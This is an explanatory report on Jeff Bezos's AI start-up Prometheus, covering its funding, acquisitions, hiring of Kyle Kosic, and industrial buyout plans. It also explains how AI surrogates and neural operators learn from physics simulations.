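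The valuation became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times put it at about $30 billion. Zawya's summary of that story attributes the figure to two people with knowledge of the deal and says it excluded the new investment. This makes it a pre-money valuation, the agreed value of the company before the new money goes in. Adding the $6.2 billion gives a post-money valuation of about $36.2 billion, so the new investors would own about 17 percent of the company.

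Wilkins's *Jeff Bezos Gathering Money to Buy Companies Gutted by AI* also describes the valuation as pre-money. Samaa TV reported only that Prometheus raised the money at a valuation of about $30 billion, which could mean before or after the investment. All three retell the same Financial Times story, so the pre-money reading is probably right, but its only sources are those two unnamed people. The valuation was very high for a company without a product. Bezos said in June 2026 that Prometheus had about 150 employees, and even by that later count, $30 billion is $200 million per employee.

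### General Agents and software that operates a computer

Prometheus's first known acquisition was General Agents, a start-up founded by Sherjil Ozair, formerly of Google DeepMind, and William Guss, formerly of OpenAI. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the deal closed in June 2025 at an undisclosed price. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it closed shortly after Ozair attended an AI event that Bajaj hosted. Both outlets were following Wired, which broke the news in late November. This probably explains why 宇航猿 dates the purchase to November.

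General Agents' product, Ace, carries out a user's typed requests by clicking and typing on their computer. It could edit videos, move data between applications and fill in booking forms. Ozair explained the training in *Ace*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. Staff carried out tasks while a program recorded their screens, mouse movements and keystrokes. General Agents then used the recordings to train the model to predict what a person would do next from what they saw on the screen. The company applied this method, called behaviour cloning, to more than a million tasks.

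One forum user asked whether Ace could learn specialised finance programs it had never encountered. Ozair replied that General Agents had designed it to do so and could easily build custom versions for lesser-known software. Engineering depends on this kind of software. An engineer may draw a part in a computer-aided design (CAD) program, export it to another that simulates how the part bends or heats up, record the new version in a product database and then order materials through a purchasing system.

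Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, argues that these programs rarely connect cleanly. Linking them usually requires each supplier to provide an interface for other software. An agent that uses the mouse and keyboard needs no such interface, so it could move a design from one program to the next, queue simulations, write the documentation and deal with suppliers. Prometheus hasn't announced what it will do with Ace, so this is an inference, though a sensible one given Ozair's answer.

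Other companies have shown that the method can at least produce shapes. Sequoia Capital reports that FDM-1, a model that a different start-up trained on video of people using computers, can make a gear in the 3D graphics program Blender. The start-up has 11 million hours of such data. Designing a gear that would survive in a gearbox is much harder, because it also requires choosing a material, setting precise tolerances and calculating the load on the teeth.

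Behaviour cloning would teach Ace which buttons engineers press, but not how to judge whether a design will work. Ace could run a badly chosen simulation as smoothly as a good one, so Prometheus needs other models to make that judgement. Recordings of experienced engineers at work might prove more useful than Ace itself. If engineers agreed to be recorded, Prometheus would learn how they get from a requirement to a finished design, including the attempts they abandon. Neither Prometheus nor the press has reported that the company collects such recordings.

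### Recruits from AI labs, industry and finance

Prometheus's most visible hires came from big AI companies. 宇航猿 lists researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and *Dream Team* adds Anthropic, Nvidia and the writing-software company Grammarly. A few employees came from Bajaj's investment firm, Foresite Capital, and others arrived with General Agents. By April 2026 the company had offices in San Francisco, London and Zurich.

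Prometheus also wanted people who had built physical things. Bajaj told CNBC that these people teach the AI researchers which problems matter and how to judge a solution. By November 2026, according to 宇航猿, the staff included veterans of aerospace, chemistry, materials, marine and energy engineering. Others came from Red Bull's Formula 1 technology business, the self-driving car company Waymo and the game-engine division of Epic Games. Some of them must have joined after March, since the company was still growing.

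eFinancialCareers' *Jeff Bezos' secretive new AI lab likes hiring from hedge funds* (2026) names three Prometheus hires who had worked in finance, but only one came straight from the industry. Shiyuan Guo had been a quantitative analyst at Citadel Securities but had moved to Anthropic before Prometheus hired him in late 2025. Jamie Watson, who joined in February 2026, had once traded credit products at Morgan Stanley but had since spent seven years at Niantic, the company behind Pokémon Go. Andrei Margeloiu joined the London office directly from the hedge fund Citadel in April 2026, and his doctoral thesis was on using neural networks to analyse data. Prometheus seems to have wanted people with strong mathematics and machine-learning skills.

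Accounts of the early team are incomplete. In April 2026 fewer than 80 people on LinkedIn said they worked for Prometheus, about half the number Bezos gave two months later. None of the accounts of the early team names anyone before Kosic as head of computing infrastructure. Someone was presumably doing that work, since the company had "acquired a lot of compute" by June, in Bezos's words, and a purchase on that scale takes time to arrange.

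### The plan to buy industrial companies

On 26 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Prometheus was raising "tens of billions of dollars" to buy companies that AI was disrupting. It would then use AI to improve their profit margins, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus Seeks Billions to Reinvent Industrial Giants With AI*. A separate holding company, which Samaa TV's summary calls a "manufacturing transformation vehicle", would make the purchases. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority was a potential investor in the new funding under discussion, and there had also been talks with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase.

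The Wall Street Journal reported on 19 March that Bezos was in talks to raise a much larger sum, $100 billion, and had met large asset managers, including on trips to the Middle East and Singapore, according to Bloomberg's summary, *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026). The Journal cited investor documents and people familiar with the plan. The plan's targets included chipmaking, defence and aerospace, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos is planning to raise $100 billion* (2026), and the documents used the same phrase, "manufacturing transformation vehicle". The two newspapers were therefore almost certainly describing one plan, and the $100 billion was not on top of the earlier tens of billions.

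The Observer's *Dream Team* article, published in April, mistakenly gives the size of the fund as $100 million. The Journal reported $100 billion, and Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE both repeated that figure. A fund of $100 million would have been less than 2 percent of what Prometheus had already raised for itself, and hardly enough to buy a chipmaker.

Raising $100 billion was ambitious even for Bezos. Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026) points out that SoftBank's Vision Fund is the only private fund to have raised anything close to that much. That fund depended heavily on Middle Eastern state investors, who Axios thought might be more cautious this time. Fortune (2026) made the same comparison and expected Bezos's plan to have effects well beyond the business world.

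Axios's own sources confirmed that the fund was connected to Prometheus, but didn't say whether Prometheus would own it or only sell AI to the companies the fund bought. The Journal wrote of speeding up the companies' "path to automation", which suggests robots replacing factory workers, but Axios's sources described work that comes before production, such as prototyping and choosing materials.

Axios compared the plan to a private equity roll-up, in which an investor buys many companies in one industry and changes them all in the same way. Prometheus could also train its models on an acquired company's drawings, test results and production records, and the company would then use the improved models to design better products. There is less evidence for this data motive than for the rest of the plan. Axios included it in its June description of the reported effort, but Bezos and Bajaj declined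 to discuss it, and summaries of the Financial Times story focus on profit margins.

### Is buying companies a good way to get data?

Much of the data that Prometheus wants isn't for sale. The founders acknowledged to Axios that there is no "Internet of manufacturing data" to copy, and a manufacturer's records of what failed and why may be among its most valuable secrets. At a conference held by the news company Semafor in November 2026, Bezos advised companies with unique data not to share it, according to 宇航猿. A company that owns a manufacturer doesn't need permission to use its data, and can also test unfinished software on a real production line without first persuading a cautious customer.

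Ownership would also let Prometheus keep more of the benefit. A hypothetical manufacturer with a yearly profit of $100 million might sell for ten times that, or $1 billion. If AI cut its costs by $50 million a year, it would be worth $1.5 billion at the same multiple, a gain of $500 million for its owner. A software supplier that charged a fifth of the savings would earn $10 million a year. But the supplier would risk very little, while the owner would have to put up $1 billion and run a factory. If the AI didn't work, the owner would be left with an ordinary manufacturer, possibly one in decline.

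The data may also be much poorer than a buyer hopes. In precision casting, according to 宇航猿, experienced workers check X-ray images for cracks and then add insulation to parts of the mould, relying on judgement and repeated trials. Many traditional factories don't have basic digital monitoring equipment. Prometheus would have to install sensors and wait for them to collect data, although an owner can do that more easily than an outsider. Defence and aerospace companies hold better records, but their customers may own the designs, and export-control laws limit who can see the designs.

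Buying companies would also leave large gaps in the manufacturing processes covered by Prometheus's data. Bezos told CNBC that there are "literally thousands" of these processes. At $1 billion each, $100 billion would buy 100 companies, and although each would use many processes, these would overlap. Prometheus would need data from companies it doesn't own, and they would have good reason to refuse if it owned one of their competitors.

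Prometheus may not need so much private data. At the November conference, Bajaj said that the company generates training data with its own physics simulations, which reduces its dependence on other companies' records. If that works well, owning a few factories would still be useful for checking the simulations against reality, but spending $100 billion mainly on data would make little sense. A fund of that size has to succeed as an investment in manufacturing.

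Wilkins objects that Bezos would profit from a disruption his own company helps to cause, a strategy Wilkins calls "break it, then buy it". The charge was premature in early 2026 because Prometheus had released no product and so could hardly have damaged any manufacturer. It would be fair if the company later sold tools that weakened manufacturers and then bought those manufacturers cheaply.

### What had come of the plan by December 2026

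By early December 2026, neither Bezos nor Bajaj had announced a completed fund or the purchase of an industrial company. Their descriptions of the idea had also become more modest. In June Bezos told CNBC that "we may buy parts of companies" that could benefit from the technology, and then help them improve their manufacturing. He was reluctant to accept the interviewer's comparison with private equity, and said that it was too early to discuss the details and that the plan was "still in work".

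At the November conference he talked about investing in some of the companies that use Prometheus's tools, so that Prometheus would share in their gains. 宇航猿 also reports that he said the company couldn't be a "walled garden" and had to work with thousands of outside firms. A customer can accept a supplier much more easily as a minority shareholder than as an owner.

Bezos could also have combined Prometheus with his other companies, which would have given it rockets, warehouses and data centers to learn from. When the interviewer asked in November about merging it with Amazon and Blue Origin, he laughed off the question as "such a funny idea" and added, "I have nothing to announce", according to *Such A Funny Idea* (Tiarsmith, 2026).

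The plan for a $100 billion fund has probably shrunk, though Bezos could still be raising money for it privately. JPMorgan's chief executive had been in talks with the founders, and by June the bank had invested in Prometheus itself rather than in the fund.

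## The April 2026 report and Kosic's move from OpenAI

Cristina Criddle and George Hammond of the Financial Times reported Kosic's move on 6 April 2026 in "Jeff Bezos's new lab hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI". He had probably left OpenAI about five months earlier. The article also returned to Prometheus's plan to buy industrial companies, which the newspaper had described less than six weeks before. Readers without a subscription know the article mainly through summaries, including those by The Decoder, Sherwood News, Jeanfrancois and National Technology News (*Bezos’s AI start-up poaches xAI co-founder from OpenAI*).

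### What the article claimed, and on whose word

| Claim | Source that the summaries give | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Kosic left OpenAI for Prometheus | None beyond the newspaper | OpenAI declined to comment |
| He will work on AI infrastructure | None beyond the newspaper | His title and rank are unknown |
| He led the infrastructure of Colossus | None beyond the newspaper | He left xAI before the first rack arrived |
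| Prometheus is hiring fast and has hundreds of staff | "People familiar with the matter", for the fast hiring | The founders gave about 150 in June |
| It wants a model that understands the laws of physics | A source close to the company | The founders described a similar aim in June |
| It has "the largest corpus of data on engineering" | A quotation whose speaker is unclear | Outsiders can't check it |
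| It might become a "Berkshire Hathaway-type holding company" | A person familiar with the company | No purchase of an industrial company by early December |

The unnamed insiders seem to have talked mostly about the company's strategy, and it isn't clear who told the newspaper about Kosic. But the report that Prometheus hired him is still very likely true. According to *Dream Team*, OpenAI declined to comment on his departure. It could easily have denied the departure if he still worked there. His LinkedIn profile is also consistent with the report, although it doesn't name Prometheus.

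The boast about data is harder to assess. Aircraft and engine makers don't publish the size of their archives, so nobody could rank Prometheus's collection against theirs. According to *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026), Bajaj later told Semafor that Prometheus creates most of its data itself and obtains the rest where it can. Some of the data is test results from manufacturers that the founders wouldn't name. A company that creates its own data can generate about as much as its computers allow, so calling the collection the "largest" doesn't show how much of it comes from real machines.

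Other outlets added their own mistakes. A short news item, *Jeff Bezos’ AI lab poaches xAI cofounder Kyle Kozic from OpenAI*, misspells Kosic's name. TechDefused's *Jeff Bezos's AI lab hires xAI co-founder Kyle Kozic* has the same misspelling and wrongly credits the Financial Times with the short item's description of Prometheus as "well-funded" and focused on improving manufacturing. Its writer probably worked from the short item without seeing the original.

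LatestLY's description of his job is more misleading. The Decoder, Sherwood News and Jeanfrancois all wrote that Kosic would work on AI infrastructure, but LatestLY expected him to "spearhead" it. That wording implies he will head a department, although his rank is unknown, and makes the hire seem more significant to anyone trying to infer the company's plans from it.

### Hundreds of employees, or 150?

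"Hundreds" normally means at least 200, but in June Bezos told CNBC that Prometheus had "a team of about 150 people", and he and Bajaj gave Axios the same figure. National Technology News, summarising the Financial Times story in April, wrote "over 120" instead of "hundreds". That number may come from an online encyclopedia, since Wikiwand's *Project Prometheus (company)* lists more than 120 employees as of December 2025.

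If the company grew steadily from 120 people in December to 150 in June, it had about 140 in April. Its LinkedIn page gave a range of 51 to 200. If Prometheus had employed "hundreds" in April, meaning at least 200, it would have had to lose at least a quarter of its staff in the two months before it announced a $12 billion funding round, and nobody reported such a loss. The newspaper's source may have included contractors or people who had accepted offers but not yet started, but more likely someone rounded up.

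The difference matters a little for Kosic. In a company of 140 people in three cities, including physicists, mechanical engineers and AI researchers, the group that looks after the computers can't be very big. An experienced engineer would have real influence there whatever his title.

### When did he move?

National Technology News reported that Kosic's LinkedIn profile describes him as a "builder" at a stealth startup (one that keeps its work secret) since he left OpenAI in "November of 2026". The article appeared in April 2026, so the date must be a misprint.

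Kosic's move probably took place in November 2025. Either that date or November 2024 would require only one wrong digit, and the earlier date would fit Bezos and Bajaj's account that they started their work in late 2024. But Kosic would then have left OpenAI six months after returning to it, and the press would have taken 17 months to notice. It would also be odd for the Financial Times to present such an old move as news.

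A five-month delay is easier to believe. Kosic doesn't seem to announce his moves, and his exit from xAI took about two months to reach the press. eFinancialCareers calls Prometheus employees "extremely secretive", and many don't name the company on LinkedIn.

The safest estimate is that Kosic joined Prometheus between November 2025 and early April 2026, probably near the beginning of that period. The simplest explanation for the "stealth startup" on his profile is that he went straight from OpenAI to Prometheus and kept its name off the profile. The phrase could refer to another company, and he might have spent the winter on his own project before joining Prometheus in the spring, but there is no evidence of that. IQ.wiki says he left OpenAI in early April, but it took that date from the news coverage, so it shows only when the story was published.

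The November date puts Kosic's second period at OpenAI at about 18 months, much longer than the 11 months he spent at xAI. It also makes it more likely that he helped choose Prometheus's computers, since he would have had seven months to influence the purchases that Bezos described in June, instead of the two months an April arrival would have given him. He would still have inherited some decisions from the company's first year.

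### How xAI lost its founders

All 11 people who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026, before the April report of Kosic's new job. Kosic was the first to leave, according to IQ.wiki.

| Left xAI | Co-founder | Role or reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Kyle Kosic | Returned to OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Christian Szegedy | Had come from Google |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Left to start a venture capital firm |
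| January 2026 | Greg Yang | Left for health reasons |
| February 2026 | Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team |
| February 2026 | Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety |
| By mid-March 2026 | Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard, an AI agent for office work |
| By mid-March 2026 | Zihang Dai | Role not reported |
| March 2026 | Guodong Zhang | Oversaw image generation |
| March 2026 | Manuel Kroiss | Led the pretraining team |
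| March 2026 | Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" |

The departures were slow at first, with ten months between Kosic's exit and Szegedy's and another six before Babuschkin's. Then at least six of the 11 left in February and March 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Wu announced his departure a week later, and Ba followed the next day.

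Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*, an article for Fortune, that six of the founders had left by then. Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba had left within about a year. Kosic had left much earlier, though Nolan mistakenly counted him among the recent exits.

On 12 March, the day Zhang announced that he had left, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). At a staff meeting in February, he had presented the exits as part of a planned reorganisation and suggested that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026), about a dozen senior engineers had also left, and xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard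 after Pohlen's departure.

The founders left for different reasons. Yang was ill and Babuschkin wanted to invest. Ba reportedly left amid tension over demands for better models, and xAI's products were struggling against OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The merger may have encouraged some of the others to leave, since a change of owner is a natural time to go, but the reports don't establish that.

Musk's remark is almost no evidence about Kosic's work, even though infrastructure engineers like him build the foundations of an AI company. The Next Web connects the remark with xAI's coding tools, which Musk admitted were behind those of its competitors, and counts the Colossus cluster among the company's remaining strengths.

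### Does the hire belong to that exodus?

Nordeen, the last of Musk's 11 co-founders at xAI, left on 27 March, ten days before the Financial Times story. Some outlets connected this departure to Kosic's move. Sherwood News noted that Musk was the only founder still at xAI, and LatestLY described Kosic's move as part of a wider shift in which all 11 had left.

Kosic's move to Prometheus has only a weak connection to xAI's problems in early 2026. He had left xAI two years earlier, and Prometheus hired him from OpenAI, so those problems didn't drive him out of xAI even if he moved in April. If he left OpenAI in November 2025, he did so before the SpaceX merger and before eight of the other ten co-founders had left xAI, so the problems can't have caused his move.

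Kosic's departure does not clearly fit the exodus reading, even as an early warning of the trouble that later drove out the others. He has given no public reason for leaving, and he went back to an employer he knew. He also left before xAI had built Colossus or raised most of its money, when the company was very different from the one Musk decided to rebuild.

Kosic's departure fits better into the ordinary movement of staff between AI companies. In January, Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several key employees had left Murati's company, Thinking Machines, and gone back to OpenAI. Kosic had also left OpenAI for a new company with a famous founder, and he returned in 2024 after about a year. He then left for another such company.

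The xAI label probably lasted because it made a better headline. Hoffman recalls that Musk called Bezos a "copycat" on X when news of Prometheus leaked in November 2025. "Bezos hires Musk's co-founder" continues that rivalry and would attract more readers than "Bezos hires OpenAI engineer", though the latter describes the move more accurately.

### Competition for infrastructure engineers

Kosic's pay isn't public. Meta reportedly offered packages of up to $300 million over four years to keep its top AI researchers, according to The Next Web, but offers to a handful of star researchers are a poor guide to what companies pay the people who run their clusters.

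Prometheus's earlier offer to Anandkumar and Jenik is a better clue. Bajaj offered them a combined salary that, if split equally, would have given Jenik, the infrastructure engineer of the two, $500,000 to $1 million a year. Their stake was worth far more, but it was meant for people who would help lead the company, and an engineer who joined a year later would have received a much smaller share.

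Where senior people move is more informative than the pay. OpenAI rehired Kosic in May 2024 and in July 2025 hired Ruddarraju, who ran infrastructure engineering at xAI after Kosic left. They are the two engineers best known for running xAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI then lost Kosic to Prometheus. These are only two people, but few people have done this job.

Hiring was also difficult more generally. In March Musk apologised to talented people whom xAI had rejected over the years, and said that he and a colleague were going back through their applications. xAI also hired two employees of Cursor, which makes coding tools. According to eFinancialCareers' analysis of LinkedIn, more than 150 people from hedge funds and trading firms had joined Anthropic or OpenAI within a year. This shows how widely AI companies were recruiting, but the recruits it names were mostly traders and quantitative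 analysts, so it is weak evidence of a shortage of people who can repair a broken training run.

How much a company should be willing to pay for a good infrastructure engineer depends partly on how many GPUs it runs. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, a round number chosen for illustration, a cluster of 10,000 costs about $263 million a year. An engineer who raises the share of time that the cluster spends on useful work by five percentage points gains the company about $13 million worth of computing a year. The same improvement is worth about $1.3 million on 1,000 GPUs and about $131 million on 100,000.

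The real difference is probably larger, because small clusters have less room for improvement. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, a job on 1,000 GPUs would stop about once every two days, compared with once every half hour on 100,000. The gain would be the work of a whole team, and some of it would come from software that anyone can download. Still, the difference explains why a company with a huge cluster might pay an infrastructure engineer as much as a leading researcher, which would be a mistake for a company with a small one.

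Such gains are even more valuable because chips are scarce. Bezos told Hoffman that computing power is "absolutely" in short supply and probably will be for some time.

### A sign of very large clusters?

The sums above are the best argument for seeing the hire as a sign that Prometheus meant to join OpenAI, Meta and xAI in running very large clusters. Kosic specializes in keeping enormous training runs going, a skill that is useful mainly at that scale. Someone with his record could work at almost any AI company, so he would presumably want a problem of that size.

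Other evidence from the same months supports this. Bajaj had courted Jenik more than a year earlier, and Kosic was one of many infrastructure specialists Prometheus recruited. The company had $6.2 billion and was seeking another $6 billion in April. In June Bezos called its work "very compute intensive" and said computing would take a big chunk of the money it had raised. By then Prometheus operated a large GPU cluster for its own use and bought more capacity from other providers, according to Hoffman.

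There is also a good case that the hire was less dramatic than that. Prometheus took on one engineer, at an unknown rank, while it was hiring widely. Margeloiu announced his move from Citadel in the same week as the Financial Times story, and nobody took it as a sign that Prometheus was moving into finance. Newspapers would probably have ignored an equally skilled engineer who took Kosic's job but had no connection to Musk.

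"Builder" is a title that a department head or a junior programmer could use. The founders praised their team at length in interviews in June. When CNBC's interviewer asked whether they had enough computing power, Bezos talked about money and suppliers and didn't mention Kosic. This is only weak evidence that Kosic isn't in charge, because chief executives often avoid naming staff whom competitors might poach.

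His experience would also suit a more modest plan than putting 100,000 GPUs in one building. Bezos told CNBC that Prometheus gets its computing from "a multitude of sources" because supplies are tight. That sounds more like several clusters in different places than one giant machine. Running them requires software that works the same way on rented and owned hardware, and xAI was looking for infrastructure engineers with that expertise at about the time Kosic left. His two years at OnScale, spreading engineering simulations over many machines, would be useful too.

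Kosic's hire is only weak evidence that Prometheus is planning a single cluster of at least 100,000 GPUs. Suppose you had put the chance of such a plan at 30 percent before hearing about the hire. A company with that plan would very likely hire someone like him, say with a probability of 90 percent, but a company planning several smaller clusters might well do so too, say with a probability of 60 percent. The hire then multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the 30 percent to about 39 percent.

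The answer depends mostly on the 60 percent estimate. If a company with smaller clusters would hire such a person only 20 percent of the time, the answer rises to about 66 percent. But Prometheus had billions of dollars and a well-known founder, so it could afford an engineer with more experience than it needed. For that reason, 60 percent seems closer to the truth than 20 percent.

Money was a limit for Prometheus in April. At the same $3 an hour, 100,000 GPUs would cost about $2.6 billion a year, so the first $6.2 billion would have paid for a little over two years if the company had spent it on nothing else, including salaries and data. The new funding in June made a cluster of that size much easier to afford. With that funding, the founders' plans may also have grown after they hired Kosic, in which case we can't infer much about their later plans from his arrival.

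The hire probably means that Prometheus wanted to run serious computing itself rather than leave everything to a cloud provider. Hoffman's report of an internal cluster is much stronger evidence for that than anything in Kosic's career. However, the report doesn't give the number of GPUs, and a company of 150 people could reasonably call a cluster of a few thousand large.

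## Why AI for engineering needs so much computing

Prometheus needs so much computing mainly because it has to make most of its own training data. Companies that train chatbots can start with text from the internet, but the founders told Axios in June 2026 that manufacturing has no equivalent. Bezos told CNBC the same day that Prometheus has to create its own data sets, which he described as a second large expense on top of computing. The two expenses overlap because one way to create engineering data is to simulate physics on a computer.

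In the same interview, Bezos said it was "easy to imagine" Prometheus renting computers from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and that any such deal would be at arm's length. He said the company already used many sources, and Bajaj added, "Including AWS." AWS is the only supplier either has named. Prometheus also operates the GPU cluster that Hoffman reported, but its size is unknown.

In November 宇航猿 wrote that Kosic personally runs the company's computing infrastructure and has committed much of its funding to computing purchases. The article gives no source for this and also repeats the claim that he led the construction of Colossus, so the writer may have inferred it from the April headlines. If it were reliable, it would settle the question of his rank.

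Prometheus hasn't disclosed how it trains its models, and its founders declined to tell Axios in June. 宇航猿 describes AI models that imitate simulations and a single model covering several kinds of physics, without giving a source. Other companies and university groups have published a lot about tools like these, so the general method is public.

### From a drawing to a training set

A simulation predicts how a design will behave by solving the equations of physics numerically. To simulate a bracket that holds a pump to an engine, an engineer draws it in a CAD program, and other software divides the drawing into, say, a million small cells. The engineer then chooses the metal and sets the boundary conditions, such as which faces can't move and what forces push on the others.

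The program assumes that the metal inside each cell deforms in a simple way, so it can work out the stress from the movement of the cell's corners. Neighbouring cells share corners, and the forces at every corner have to balance. A million cells give about three million linked equations, one for each direction each corner can move. Solving them together shows how far the bracket bends and where it might crack. Programs calculate heat and air flow in much the same way, using different equations. If the flow changes over time, they repeat the calculation for thousands of small time steps.

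Smaller cells usually give a better answer but require much more computation. Halving the width of the cells makes eight times as many of them. In many flow simulations, the fluid must not travel further than about one cell per time step, so the program also needs twice as many steps, and the whole calculation takes 16 times as much computation. In turbulent flow, the computation needed to calculate every eddy rises roughly with the cube of the Reynolds number, a measure of the fluid's momentum relative to its stickiness. A flow with ten times the Reynolds number therefore needs about a thousand times as much computation. Engineers approximate the small eddies to avoid this, but the approximation introduces errors.

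Real products also combine several kinds of physics. According to 宇航猿, Bajaj gave the example of the radio module in a phone, whose designers have to deal with heat, mechanical stress and electromagnetic behaviour at once. Just setting up a conventional simulation can take days or weeks, according to the same article. An engineer can tolerate that for one important design, but a training set needs thousands of simulations, so its makers have to automate the setup before they can use a large cluster.

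Engineers can train an AI model, called a surrogate, to predict the results of simulations with much less computing. To build the training set for a bracket, for example, they vary its thickness, the position of its holes and the load on it, and run a simulation of each version. Training works much as it does for a language model, except that the simulations provide the right answers. The surrogate can then produce a prediction in seconds or less because it only performs a fixed series of multiplications. But it reproduces any errors in the simulations unless the engineers add measurements from real parts to the training set.

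An AI agent can then use the surrogate to search for better designs. It might propose 10,000 brackets, pick the best 100 with the surrogate, simulate those properly and recommend three for engineers to build and test. If a simulation takes 10 processor-hours, this search takes about 1,000 processor-hours instead of 100,000. PhysicsX, whose customers build surrogates on its platform, is also working on this and has advertised for a principal engineer to define how AI agents will change engineering work in aerospace, chipmaking and other manufacturing.

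Physical tests are still necessary because a simulation can be wrong about the metal, the friction between parts or the way a factory will make them. An engineering website's article, *Prometheus and the Artificial General Engineer*, identifies the hard part as the "messy loop" between a design's intent, its physical behaviour, its validation and its manufacture. Bajaj told CNBC that proving a jet engine design usually takes years of building prototypes. This limits how much time computing can save. If design calculations took three years of a ten-year engine program, making them instant would still leave seven years of other work.

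### What a neural operator learns

An ordinary neural network turns one fixed-length list of numbers into another. Engineers often need something more flexible, because the temperature of a bracket has a value at every point in the metal, however finely they divide it. *AI-Aided Engineering*, the web page of an NVIDIA research group, describes the group's main method as neural operator learning, in which a model learns "maps between functions and physical fields". A function here is a rule that gives a value at every point, and an operator turns one function into another.

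A heated rod is a simple example. Suppose the rod has a length of 1 and both its ends stay at zero degrees. A heater supplies heat f(x) at each point x, and the temperature u(x) settles into a pattern that satisfies

−k × u″(x) = f(x)

where k is how well the rod conducts heat and u″ is the curvature of the temperature graph. A conventional program solves this for one heating pattern and then starts again for the next. The operator is the general rule that turns any heating pattern into the right temperature pattern.

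For the rod, mathematicians know the rule exactly. You write the heating as a sum of waves, sin(πx), sin(2πx) and so on, where the nth wave has strength fₙ. The temperature is made up of the same waves with new strengths:

uₙ = fₙ / (k × n² × π²)

So solving the equation just means multiplying each wave by the right number. The third wave shrinks nine times as much as the first, which is why a narrow hot spot in the heating produces a smoother bump in the temperature.

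Li, Kovachki and colleagues applied this idea in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020) to problems where nobody knows the multipliers. Anandkumar, whom Bajaj later tried to recruit, was a co-author. Each layer of their network splits its input into waves, drops the finest ones, multiplies the rest by numbers learned from simulations, and recombines them. It then adds the result of a simpler calculation at each point and applies a nonlinear step, so the network can handle equations more complicated than the rod's. Because the learned numbers apply to waves, not mesh points, the same network can work on a coarse or a fine mesh. But dropping the finest waves makes sharp features, such as cracks and shock waves, hard to predict.

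A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary, while a neural operator predicts continuous quantities, such as pressure, over a whole region at once. Neural operators usually learn from simulations or measurements instead of human-written text. Bajaj made a similar distinction on CNBC, saying that engineers work with shapes, and with three-dimensional forces and fields that change over time.

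The two technologies overlap more than the news coverage suggests. According to Dastin, the model built by Anandkumar and Jenik's company, Accelerated Understanding, doesn't use the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Other successful surrogates do, to process points in space instead of words. An agent that takes instructions from an engineer also needs a language model, so Prometheus probably has to run both kinds of model. Bezos told CNBC that Prometheus isn't building robots or "world models", a term for AI that learns how its surroundings change, often from video. According to 宇航猿, he also said in November that it doesn't make language models for chatting. That doesn't rule out a language model that takes instructions inside an engineering tool.

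### When a surrogate pays for itself

Making a surrogate is expensive before it saves anything. As an illustration, suppose a company runs 10,000 simulations at 10 processor-hours each and then spends 20,000 hours on training, for a total of 120,000 hours. Each later question to the surrogate replaces a 10-hour simulation and costs almost nothing, so the surrogate pays for itself after about 12,000 questions. In general, the number is

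N = (n × c + t) / (c − q)

where n is the number of training simulations, c the cost of each, t the cost of training and q the cost of asking the surrogate one question. If a new question would otherwise need the same kind of simulation that produced the training data, N can't be smaller than n, because the company has to answer at least as many new questions as it simulated for training.

Twelve thousand questions isn't many for an automated search, because a bracket with ten dimensions and three possible values for each has 59,049 versions. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

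| Change to the example | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 12,000 |
| Engineers check one answer in ten with a full simulation | about 13,300 |
| The surrogate needs 5,000 more simulations and a second round of training | 19,000 |
| A 1-hour simulation would have answered the later questions well enough | 120,000 |
| A training hour costs 60 times as much as a simulation hour | 130,000 |

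The last row is realistic if the simulations run on ordinary processor cores at 5 cents an hour and the training runs on GPUs at $3 an hour. Adding the two as "processor-hours" hides this difference in price.

A surrogate may be worth paying for even if it never saves any computing. The company can run its 10,000 simulations in parallel, before anyone needs them, and an engineer with a question then gets an answer in seconds instead of waiting 10 hours.

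This surrogate covers only one kind of part. Prometheus wants to help with any physical product, and Bezos says there are thousands of manufacturing processes. If a thousand surrogates each needed as much computing as the one in the example, they would take 120 million processor-hours, or 500 days on 10,000 processors. One broad model might need far fewer simulations if what it learned about heat in an engine also helped with heat in a phone. Prometheus is relying on something like this, but 宇航猿 quotes an anonymous early researcher at the company as saying there is no such thing as "one general engineer".

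### How accurate and fast are surrogates?

In *AB-UPT*, Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate to predict the air flow around cars. Their most demanding data set contains simulations of 500 versions of one car body, and each simulation has about 150 million cells. The surrogate was more accurate than the earlier ones they compared it with, and its predictions of the pressure on the car's surface were off by a few percent. It predicts the flow around a new shape within seconds and can work directly from a CAD drawing, so nobody has to prepare a mesh.

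Training it took less than a day on one GPU. Each simulation had taken roughly 60,000 processor-hours, or about 30 million hours for the whole set. At the prices above, the simulations would cost about $1.5 million and a training run no more than $72. Even with hundreds of trial runs, the simulations would account for nearly all the expense. AI work based on very accurate simulations of a single kind of product may therefore need a huge amount of computing but hardly any of the large-scale training that Kosic is known for.

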